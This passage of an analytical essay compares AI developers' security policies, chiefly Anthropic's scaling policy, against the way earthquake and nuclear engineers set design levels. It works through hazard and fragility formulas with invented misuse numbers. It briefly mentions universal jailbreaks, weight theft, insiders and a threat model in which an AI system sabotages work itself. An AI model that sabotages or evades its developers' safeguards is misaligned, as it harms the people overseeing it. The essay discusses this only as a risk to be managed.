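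Anthropic argued that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve many people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that reliably defeats its safeguards, is more likely to cause this than a theft. In Anthropic's view, employees barely affect the risk because relatively few of them could steal the weights. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but the main danger from those models was sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft.

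Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard just before having to meet it. The timing supports his objection, because later that month Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Anthropic did publish its reasons for the change, and the timing does not make them wrong. Still, the episode comes close to defining the attacker to match the safeguards already in place.

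The reasoning also has a gap, because the number of employees who could steal the weights matters less than the number of people who could use them afterwards. A single employee who posted the weights online would let many people use the model without safeguards, as Anthropic expects a jailbreak to do. The ASL-3 report notes that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access at the centre of its threat model. Anthropic also aims to strengthen its safeguards against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The company could reply that jailbreaks are common and employees who would publish the weights are very rare. That may be right, but the policy contains no estimate of how often either happens.

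Some safeguards still apply to employees outside the scope. According to Anthropic, anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These measures also hinder sophisticated insiders, but the amendment removed Anthropic's commitment to show that the measures are sufficient.

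### Plans and recommendations in the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that under earlier versions the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still listed this version as current in early December.

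Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. The company therefore says it "cannot commit to following [the industry recommendations] unilaterally".

Most of the attackers appear in the recommendations. Three of the policy's capability thresholds show how the threat grows:

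- For models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons, safeguards should stop individuals and relatively small teams, including those who steal weights opportunistically. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet this recommendation.
- For models that help create new weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, safeguards should stop even attackers with plenty of money and staff. This probably means security close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.
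- For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, safeguards should stop users backed by the most capable states, again with security around SL4. They should also stop malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and better testing of its own safeguards.

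At the second and third thresholds, the recommendation is to defend against a stronger attacker than the one ASL-3 was written to stop. The third threshold also includes sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 excluded. Although SL4 appears in the policy, Anthropic has committed only to the work in its own plan.

A fourth threshold concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage themselves, which makes the model the adversary. The policy also allows for a smaller threat if rival developers accept a credible safety regime, because they would no longer need to treat one another as potential thieves.

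*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic reports having met the third threshold, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the documentation for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold on its own. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". When a building moves into a higher category in a building code, it must be designed for a larger load. Here, Anthropic's recommended attacker becomes a state-backed team, but the company's obligations are still the ones in its own plan.

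Anthropic also judges whether its own protection is adequate. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports, and its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Independent reviewers must examine a risk report if it covers models past the third threshold and the public version omits important information. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

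Anthropic's policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing. If such a law also let a regulator define the attacker that safeguards must withstand, the arrangement would resemble the nuclear system. GAO's experience suggests that the regulator should assess attackers before it asks companies what they can afford.

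### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. For biological weapons, a High model gives meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background, and a Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

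The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie model capabilities to RAND's scale. They recommend security around SL2 for a model that gives people with few resources serious help with weapons, and around SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3, which covers organised cybercrime, calls for more than SL2 for a similar weapons danger. Neither company has published a calculation that would show which is right.

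The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose which attackers to defend against but requires them to state their choice. Each signatory must write a "Security Goal", in effect a design-basis threat, that specifies which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others it expects.

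The Code also calls for developers to define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to leave a safety margin. The margin allows for dangerous abilities that testers missed, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. AI developers have been less successful than structural engineers at quantifying such a margin. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between a model and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic removed the buffer in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one.

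Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them with fines. In the United States, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Both state laws require a framework but let the developer choose the attacker in it.

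| Document | Attacker named | Harm covered | Probability stated? | Who sets the level | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rule | Trained, armed group, possibly with inside help | Sabotage of a plant or theft of nuclear material | No | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Commission, partly through mock attacks |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy (ASL-3 security) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and basic insiders | Mainly weapons built with a stolen model | No | Anthropic's board | Its chief executive and scaling officer, with some outside audits |
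| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Small teams up to state-backed teams and top insiders, mostly as recommendations | Weapons, sabotage by AI, accelerated research | No | Anthropic's board | Its chief executive and scaling officer, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | For biology, novices and then experts | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | OpenAI | Advisory group, leadership and board committee |
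| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Attackers matched to RAND's levels | Includes weapons, cyberattacks and accelerated research | No | Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | Whichever attackers the developer specifies, including insiders | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Developer must estimate it, in words or numbers | The developer | European Commission's AI Office |

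### Thresholds without likelihoods

Every AI document in the table uses what a model can do to decide how much protection it needs. Critics object that capability is only one part of risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to use a model to build a weapon, that one in 100 gets past the safeguards, and that one in 50 of those goes on to kill many people. That gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.004 catastrophes a year, or one every 250 years on average. If 200 groups try, the rate rises to one every 25 years. The model is equally capable in both cases, so it falls on the same side of any capability threshold.

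In practice, too, a model may cross a capability threshold while the risk it poses remains low. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for accelerated research. These findings are consistent because the threshold was meant as an early warning, but the public cannot judge how much danger they are in from knowing that a model has crossed it.

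Developers argue for thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but would have to guess how many groups will try to misuse it. With a threshold, staff also know in advance when to start building stronger safeguards. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds. They then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. American building codes use their 1% collapse target in much the same way.

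The argument is weaker where thresholds are hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The threshold for accelerated research has also changed repeatedly. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined it as two years of average progress in one. The company estimated that, each year from 2018 to 2024, computing power increased 4.2-fold, better algorithms gave a 2.8-fold gain and improvements after training gave a threefold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

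The 2026 version drops the fixed figure. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July so that it is not crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Deciding whether a model has crossed it now requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

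Thresholds are still a sensible trigger for stronger safeguards, because a developer can't wait for reliable estimates of attack rates before protecting a dangerous model. But the safety case should also give the developer's best estimate of how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed, even if the range is wide. Anthropic already made a similar judgement when it excluded sophisticated insiders on the grounds that few employees could steal the weights. If it had published even a rough number, its critics could have disputed that instead of the timing.

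## Calculation: from hazard and fragility to a design level

If a developer could estimate how many people will attack its safeguards, how hard they will try and how often they will succeed, it could calculate a design level instead of choosing one by judgement. Earthquake engineers do this by combining a site's hazard curve with a building's fragility curve, and the same formulas work for attacks on an AI model. But the answer can change by a factor of 40 or more depending on how common the most determined attackers are, which is very hard to know.

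### The hazard integral

In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, Cornell (1968) wanted to give engineers a curve relating the intensity of shaking to its probability, instead of single figures such as the "maximum credible" intensity. An engineer who knows only the 50-year value can't see how much less likely stronger shaking is, and so can't judge whether extra strength is worth its cost. Cornell also expected that seismologists would give more cautious figures for more important projects. He thought the engineer should decide how cautious to be, because the engineer knows what the building costs and how it will perform.

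For a single fault, the calculation is:

H(y) = ν × ∫ P(Y ≥ y | r) f(r) dr

H(y) is the hazard curve for the shaking Y at the site. The other terms are:

- ν is the average number of earthquakes a year on the fault, counting only those above a minimum magnitude such as 4.
- f(r) is the probability density of the distance r between the site and the next earthquake. Cornell assumed that the earthquake could start anywhere along the fault with equal probability, so f(r) follows from the geometry.
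- P(Y ≥ y | r) is the probability that an earthquake at distance r shakes the site at least as hard as y.

Cornell built the last term from two rules. The number of earthquakes falls exponentially as magnitude rises, and the acceleration at the site grows exponentially with magnitude but decreases with distance. With the constants in Cornell's worked example, an earthquake 50 km away must reach magnitude 6.0 to produce 0.1 g at the site, and about 4% of earthquakes above magnitude 4 do. At 100 km, it must reach magnitude 7.7, and only 0.25% do.

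Because both rules are exponential, the hazard curve for strong shaking is a power law:

H(x) = k0 x^(−k)

Here k0 sets the overall rate and k sets how quickly strong shaking becomes rare. In Cornell's example k is 2, so shaking twice as strong is four times as rare. Algermissen and Perkins's rough rule is that shaking doubles for each fivefold increase in return period, which gives a k of about 2.3.

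Cornell treated the shaking as fixed once the magnitude and distance were known. Real shaking varies widely around the prediction, as the Chi-Chi recordings showed. Baker (2008), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)*, gives the modern form, which includes this scatter and adds up all the sources near the site:

H(x) = Σ ν_i ∫∫ P(X > x | m, r) f_i(m) f_i(r) dm dr

For each source i, the integral now runs over magnitude m as well as distance r. The term P(X > x | m, r), previously either 0 or 1, is now the share of earthquakes of that magnitude and distance that shake the site harder than x.

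In one of Baker's examples, a source 10 km away produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more once every 50 years on average, up to a maximum of magnitude 8. Multiplying the probability of each magnitude by its chance of causing shaking above 0.2 g, and summing the results, gives 0.269. The yearly rate of such shaking is therefore 0.02 × 0.269 = 0.0054. For 1 g, the sum is only 0.0048 and the yearly rate is about 0.0001. Earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 and above make up 3% of the source's earthquakes but account for more than three-quarters of the shaking above 1 g. An analyst who misjudged how often these large earthquakes occur would therefore get the rate of strong shaking wrong, even if they had the right rate for small ones.

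### From the hazard curve to a failure rate

Suppose an engineer knew that a building would collapse at exactly 1 g and not before. The yearly rate of collapse would then be H(1 g), which the engineer could read off the hazard curve. In practice the engineer knows only that some strengths are more likely than others. Luco and colleagues therefore take the hazard at every possible strength c, weight it by the probability density f(c) of that strength, and add up the results:

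failure rate = ∫ H(c) f(c) dc

This is equivalent to going through every level of shaking and multiplying how often it occurs by the fragility at that level.

The integral has a simple solution if the hazard curve is a power law and the fragility curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the building's strength follows a bell curve. Let m now be the median strength, at which the building has a 50% chance of failing, and let b be the spread of the bell curve. If b is 0.6, the true strength has an 80% chance of lying within a factor of 2.2 of the median.

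Write the strength as ln c = ln m + bz, where z follows the standard bell curve. The hazard at that strength is then H(m) exp(−kbz). The height of the bell curve is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the integral contains the exponent −kbz − z²/2. Completing the square gives:

−kbz − z²/2 = −(z + kb)²/2 + k²b²/2

The first term on the right is the same bell curve moved sideways, and the area under it is still 1. The second term does not depend on z and comes out of the integral. The result is:

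failure rate = H(m) exp(k²b²/2)

If the engineer knew the building's strength exactly, b would be zero and the failure rate would be H(m). Uncertainty about the strength raises the rate, because being weaker than expected adds more failures than being stronger avoids. With b = 0.6, the rate is about twice H(m) when k is 2 and about five times H(m) when k is 3.

Hadjian, in *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability*, credits this formula to Kennedy and Short (1994) and checks it against a more realistic hazard curve. The formula assumes a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Real hazard curves bend downwards, so the formula tends to overstate the risk. In Hadjian's example it gave a yearly failure probability of 2.7 in 10,000 instead of the more accurate 2.4. The error was larger for a building whose strength was less uncertain.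 Booth and Baker (a different Baker), in *Simplified Methods for Seismic Reliability Analysis*, calculated the reliability of two concrete walls and found that a similar shortcut agreed with a more rigorous method to within 30%. Errors of the size found in both papers are tolerable when the alternative is a guess.

### Working back from a target

Risk-targeted design runs the calculation in reverse. The engineer starts from an acceptable failure rate and looks for the design level that produces it. Suppose a structure that meets the code has a 10% chance of failing at the design level x_D. On a bell curve the 10% point lies 1.28 spreads below the middle, so the median strength is x_D exp(1.28b). Putting this into the formula gives:

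H(x_D) = target rate × exp(1.28kb − k²b²/2)

*Risk-Informed Performance-Based Design Using Seismic Margins* (Talaat and Coman, 2025) lists the values behind the current American building standard. The spread b is 0.6, the chance of collapse in the risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake is 10%, and the target is 1% in 50 years, or about 0.0002 a year. If k is 2, the exponential is 2.27 and H(x_D) is 0.00046 a year, which gives a return period of about 2,200 years. If k is 3, the return period is about 2,500 years.

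The return period changes little with k because a higher k, meaning a steeper hazard curve, has two opposing effects. Shaking that could destroy a building of median strength becomes rarer, but a weak building adds more to the risk. By the same algebra, about a quarter of collapses occur in shaking weaker than the design level when k is 2, and about half when k is 3. Luco and colleagues originally used a spread of 0.8 and found that values from 0.6 to 1.0 made no significant difference to their maps overall.

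Because hazard curves bend and buildings differ, code writers integrate each site's actual hazard curve with a fragility curve rather than relying on the formula alone. They shift the fragility curve until the collapse rate meets the target. Spillatura, Vamvatsikos and colleagues, in *Harmonizing Seismic Performance via Risk Targeted Spectra*, tried this approach on simplified structures in six European cities. They concluded that nobody can match a risk target exactly in practice, but that making the risk more even is achievable and worthwhile.

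### The nuclear version

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.208, applies the same idea to reactors. Its target, taken from the 2005 nuclear standard, is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a structure begins to deform significantly and permanently. This happens before the structure fails, so the target includes a margin. An older method instead based its probability on the calculated chance that shaking would exceed the design level at each of 29 existing sites in the central and eastern United States.

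To reach that target, the standard multiplies its 1-in-10,000 shaking by a factor that depends on k, the slope of the hazard curve. By Talaat and Coman's formula, for a spread of 0.4, the factor is about 1.08 if k is 3 and 1.46 if k is 2. The flatter curve needs the larger factor because shaking has to increase more before it becomes ten times rarer.

The nuclear standard also limits the fragility curve at two points. The chance of unacceptable performance must be no more than 1% at the design level and no more than 10% at 1.5 times that level. The second limit guards against a cliff edge, a point just past the design level where a small increase in load causes a large increase in harm. An AI developer could do the same by testing a safeguard at the level of attacker effort it was designed for and again at several times that level. A multiple of 1.5 would probably be too small because attackers'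 resources vary so widely.

Even nuclear engineers distrust the far end of the hazard curve. Talaat and Coman point out that as reactors become more robust, more of the calculated risk comes from extremely rare shaking, for which both the hazard and the plant's response are very uncertain. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Selection of a Seismic Scenario for an EPZ Boundary Determination* (2026), an industry proposal on the size of emergency planning zones around small and advanced reactors, lists avoiding "over-reliance on the highly uncertain tails of the hazard curves" among its aims. It proposes that planners consider shaking twice as strong as the site's design level, capped at 1 g or at the shaking with a yearly chance of 3 in 100,000, whichever is stronger. This is a practical way to choose a scenario, but stronger earthquakes can still happen.

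### A worked misuse example

The same formulas can give a design level for safeguards against misuse. Every number in this example is invented.

The intensity measure is hours of skilled attack. Suppose that once every two years on average, someone spends at least 100 hours trying to get dangerous help from a model, so H(100 hours) = 0.5 a year. Let k be 1, so attacks twice as long are half as common. The strength of the safeguard is the number of hours it takes to defeat it. Its spread b is 1, which gives an 80% chance that the true strength is within a factor of 3.6 of the median. The developer will accept 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century.

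The median strength m has to satisfy:

0.5 × (100/m) × exp(0.5) = 0.01

This gives a median of about 8,240 hours. The design level, at which the safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, is 8,240 × exp(−1.28), or about 2,290 hours. That is a little more than a year's work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year.

Now change only k. If k is 0.5, an attack has to be four times as long to be half as common.

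| k | Median strength needed | Design level | Return period of attacks beyond the design level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,920 hours | 530 hours | 57 years |
| 1 | 8,240 hours | 2,290 hours | 46 years |
| 0.5 | 321,000 hours | 89,000 hours | 60 years |

The return period stays near 50 years throughout, just as it stayed between 2,200 and 2,500 years for buildings, but the number of hours changes greatly. With k at 0.5, the safeguard must withstand about 45 person-years of skilled attack. A ten-person criminal group of the kind in RAND's third class would spend about 10,000 hours in six months, while 100 people from a state agency would spend 200,000 in a year. The slope therefore determines whether the developer has to plan for one patient expert or for something approaching a state operation.

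This is because the design level depends on the ratio of attacks to acceptable successes, raised to the power 1/k. Here the ratio is 0.5/0.01, or 50, so the result is 50 when k is 1 and 50 squared, or 2,500, when k is 0.5. Tightening the target tenfold would raise the design level tenfold when k is 1 and a hundredfold when k is 0.5.

A seismologist can limit this problem by measuring the slope. Spillatura and colleagues illustrate their method with three sites that have the same 475-year acceleration, and the slopes range only from about 2.2 to 2.8. A developer would struggle to tell a k of 1 from a k of 0.5. Attacks of 1,000 hours or more would occur once in 20 years if k is 1 and once in about six years if k is 0.5. Even with perfect records, the chance of seeing none in five years would be 78% in the first case and 45% in the second, so seeing none would be only weak evidence about which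 value is right.

### Where the tail ends

A true power law has no upper limit, but earthquakes and attackers do. Cornell recognised that magnitudes may have a maximum, and warned that there was too little data on the largest earthquakes to support any assumed distribution with confidence. Baker's example stops at magnitude 8 because a fault's finite size limits the earthquakes it can produce.

If k stays at 0.5 but no attacker ever spends more than 10,000 hours, the design level falls from 89,000 hours to about 3,500. If that limit is wrong and the longer attacks do happen, a safeguard built to the lower level will fail about once every 20 years, five times as often as the developer intended.

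Excluding well-resourced states from a design-basis threat has the same effect on the calculation as this limit, because it removes the attackers most likely to succeed. The design level then depends on the reasons for excluding them. A developer should also publish the design level for several slopes, as in the table above, rather than just one.

### One scale and independent attempts

Hours of attack are a crude measure. Spectral acceleration has a similar limitation, because two earthquakes with the same value can affect the same building differently. Luco and colleagues include this variation in the spread b, along with uncertainty about materials and construction quality.

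A developer could do the same, since 100 hours of a specialist's work achieve more than 100 hours of an amateur's. In the example with k at 1, raising b from 1 to 1.5 lowers the design level only slightly, to about 2,250 hours, but nearly doubles the median strength needed, to 15,400 hours. A developer who reported only the design level would hide how much stronger the typical safeguard has to be. A wider spread also doesn't make the scale cover insiders.

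The formulas also treat events as independent. Cornell left out aftershocks and earthquake swarms, and argued that the data on the remaining, larger earthquakes did not clearly contradict this assumption. Luco and colleagues concede that treating collapse as independent from year to year is not entirely accurate, but say that the large uncertainty in the shaking makes the assumption more accurate. Collapse is not fully independent from year to year because the same building, with the same unknown weaknesses, stands there every year.

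This matters more for a safeguard whose strength is the main unknown. In the example with k at 1, suppose the whole spread comes from ignorance about a single safeguard that never changes. The average is one successful attack a century, but attacks would succeed about every 46 years if the safeguard is at the weak end of the 80% range, and about every 590 years if it is at the strong end. More testing would show the developer where in this range its safeguard lies, even without new information about attackers. Attackers who copy one another's methods would violate the assumption more seriously, because one success would then lead to many.

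### Quantitative models of AI risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two proposals from 2025 that draw on risk methods from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues propose systematic methods for identifying and analysing AI risks, and Campos and colleagues propose a framework for managing them. Ziosi and colleagues still consider the use of such methods for frontier AI comparatively limited. They also report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which they would have to do before estimating a rate for each.

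The earlier example of 20 groups a year is the failure-rate integral with one class of attacker. A developer who can't draw a smooth hazard curve could still divide attackers into a few classes and add up the failure rates from each. The table does this for the invented misuse example, with k = 1 and a median strength of 8,240 hours.

| Effort | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successes a year | Share of all successes |
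|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 hours | 0.45 | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 hours | 0.045 | 12% | 0.0055 | 55% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | 0.0045 | 79% | 0.0035 | 35% |
| More than 100,000 hours | 0.0005 | nearly 100% | 0.0005 | 5% |

The two middle rows contain a tenth of the attempts but nine-tenths of the successes, much as the few large earthquakes in Baker's example cause most of the strong shaking. About 83% of successes come from attacks beyond the 2,290-hour design level. A developer that proved its safeguard met the design level would therefore have examined the range where few successes occur, and would be relying on the assumed shape of the fragility curve for the rest of the range.

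Testers can estimate the chance of success in the table's first row by attacking the safeguard themselves, and perhaps in part of the second row if they have a large budget. Testing cannot fill in the attempts column, which has to come from records of past attacks or from people who study attackers.

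## Records of past events: what earthquake and attack histories can support

Seismologists estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur from a catalogue, which lists the dates, locations and magnitudes of past earthquakes. A developer would need a similar list of past attacks to estimate how many to expect at each level of effort. But design levels depend mostly on large events, and catalogues contain far fewer of these than small ones.

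### From a catalogue to a hazard curve

In most regions, earthquakes become rarer by about the same factor with each step up in magnitude. Seismologists call this the Gutenberg-Richter relation:

log10 N(m) = a − bm

N(m) is the average number of earthquakes a year of magnitude m or greater, a sets the overall rate, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. In many regions b is close to 1, so earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are about ten times rarer than those of magnitude 5 or more. This is the same relation as Cornell's rule that the number of earthquakes falls exponentially with magnitude.

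Suppose a catalogue covers 50 years and contains 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, or two a year (invented numbers). If b is 1, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more should occur 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The catalogue has only about a 10% chance of containing one, so the analyst gets this rate by extending the line fitted to the smaller earthquakes.

The line must end at some magnitude because faults have a finite size. The analyst therefore assumes a maximum magnitude and subtracts the rate the line gives for anything larger. With a maximum of 7.5, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur about once in 730 years, and with a maximum of 8, about once in 560 years. The choice matters much more for earthquakes above magnitude 7.5, which never occur under the first assumption but occur about once in 2,300 years under the second. The analyst then combines these rates with the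 usual scatter in shaking in the hazard integral to produce the hazard curve.

### Mistaking the largest on record for the largest possible

Earthquake catalogues are a poor guide to the maximum magnitude a fault can produce. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, describe how catalogues misled seismologists studying subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. A 1980 comparison of the largest known earthquake in each zone seemed to show that magnitude 9 earthquakes happened only where young seafloor was sinking quickly. This was plausible because young seafloor is buoyant and might press harder against the plate above. The pattern implied that the fault off Sumatra could produce an earthquake of about magnitude 8 at most. In December 2004 it produced one of magnitude 9.3, and the pattern disappeared when researchers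 collected better data.

Magnitude 9 earthquakes are about ten times rarer than magnitude 8 ones and occur less than once a decade worldwide. Seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. They mistook the largest earthquake each zone had produced for the largest it could produce, and Japan's official hazard map still contained this mistake in 2011.

Geologists can extend a short earthquake record by studying deposits from ancient tsunamis. Near Sumatra, they found deposits from a huge tsunami about 600 years ago, which fits an estimate from plate motion that giant earthquakes there are about 500 years apart. Along the Kuril trench, north of Japan, deposits showed that earthquakes much larger than any on record had occurred. The largest recorded earthquakes accounted for only a third of the movement between the plates, and seismologists had assumed that the rest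 happened smoothly, without earthquakes.

Plate motion is a useful check on earthquake records because it doesn't depend on which earthquakes occurred while people were keeping records. Satellite measurements showed that the two sides of the Longmenshan fault in Sichuan were moving by 1 to 3 mm a year, enough to build up the strain for a magnitude 7 earthquake in 500 to 1,000 years. A hazard map that relied on the fault's quiet recent history rated the danger as low. In 2008 the fault produced a magnitude 7.9 earthquake that killed more than 80,000 people.

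A record can also make events look more regular than they are. The San Andreas Fault near Parkfield, California, had produced a magnitude 6 earthquake about every 22 years, most recently in 1966. The US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993, but it came in 2004.

### Can an earthquake prove a hazard map wrong?

Stein and colleagues think such errors are common enough to cast doubt on hazard maps in general. The Japanese map gave the area struck in 2011 less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking strong enough to damage well-built structures, which corresponds to a return period of at least 30,000 years. The shaking came within two years. In Christchurch, an aftershock in February 2011 shook the city harder than the New Zealand map predicted for the next 10,000 years. Stein and colleagues attribute such failures to some mix of wrong physics,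 wrong assumptions, missing data and bad luck. They want mapmakers to publish the uncertainty in their maps and to test them against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere.

Stein, Geller and Liu had made a shorter version of this case in 2011. Hanks, Beroza and Toda replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (2012) that the argument confused where earthquakes happen with how often shaking exceeds a given level at a site. One of the critics' main pieces of evidence was that, since 1979, the Japanese earthquakes that killed ten or more people had struck places with relatively low mapped hazard. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because low-hazard areas may still have most of the deadly earthquakes if they cover most of the country, and the number of deaths also depends on the buildings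 and the local population.

Iervolino (2013), in *Probabilities and Fallacies*, argues that no individual earthquake can validate a hazard map. Suppose a map says a town will experience a certain level of shaking once every 475 years on average, but the true average is once every 100 years. The chance of that shaking in any 12 years is 11%, compared with 2.5% if the map is right. If the shaking exceeded the mapped level in a town chosen beforehand, that would therefore be some evidence against the map. But critics usually choose the town after the earthquake, and in a country with hundreds of towns, shaking will often exceed the mapped level in at least one of them even if the map is right.

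Iervolino is right that one earthquake cannot show that a probability of 1 in 475 is wrong, but it can refute a model that ruled the earthquake out. The Japanese map assumed that different segments of the trench would not break together, and in 2011 five of them did. Likewise, a single attack by a group that an AI developer had dismissed as uninterested should refute that assumption, though it would be little evidence of how often such groups attack.

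### Testing maps at many sites

Researchers have to combine many sites to test the rates themselves. Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*, used 99,885 records from 690 stations in California. For each station, they calculated the chance that shaking would exceed a given level while the station was running. They added up these chances and compared the total with the number of stations that recorded such shaking.

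Unlike Calderon and Baker, Mak and Schorlemmer could estimate how long each station had been running. They checked whether it had reported every earthquake that should have shaken it noticeably, and kept only stations with at least five years of apparently complete records. The observed peak accelerations were broadly consistent with the US maps. The maps predicted more of the slower shaking that affects taller buildings than California experienced.

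The selected stations have about 6,700 years of combined records, judging from the published ranges. If a map is correct, about 14 stations should have exceeded their 475-year level, fewer than three their 2,475-year level, and probably none their 10,000-year level. Nearby stations record the same earthquakes, so they provide less information than these totals suggest. The test supports the maps for fairly common shaking but provides little evidence about the level used for nuclear plants.

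Other comparisons suggest that maps predict too much shaking, the opposite of the problem in Japan. In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (2024), Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, including Stein, found this overprediction in California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France. Much of the gap came from the equations that convert ground motion into the intensity scale used in historical accounts, so the maps may be more accurate than these comparisons imply.

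Cito, Vitale and Iervolino (2024), in *Exceedance of probabilistic seismic hazard maps*, found that shaking between 2008 and 2019 exceeded the mapped values across about a tenth as much of Italy as the maps implied. For example, if a map is correct, shaking should exceed its 475-year values across about 2.5% of the country, on average, in twelve years. The shortfall was similar for every map they tested, so the comparison does little to settle which map Italy should use. According to Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, disagreement between equally legitimate maps has contributed to a public dispute in Italy, and the government has delayed adopting a new map.

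Twelve years may also be too short. Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, generated artificial earthquake histories from a map's assumptions, so the map was correct by construction. On average the simulated shaking matched the map, but individual histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes caused shaking far above the mapped values. A correct map can therefore seem to overstate the hazard for decades and then, after one earthquake, seem to greatly understate it.

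How well a hazard map scores also depends on the test. innovations-report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps* describes a study in which uniform and randomly shuffled maps of Japan did better than the published ones on the most common measure, which is whether shaking exceeds the mapped value at the expected share of sites. A map can do well on this measure while putting the hazard in the wrong places, much as a developer could predict the right number of attacks but expect them from the wrong people.

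### Yucca Mountain and the one-in-100-million earthquake

Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, is the designated site for the most radioactive nuclear waste in the United States. Several dozen specialists completed a three-year study of its seismic hazard in 1998. Because the waste must stay isolated for a very long time, analysts later extended the hazard curve to shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, or 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

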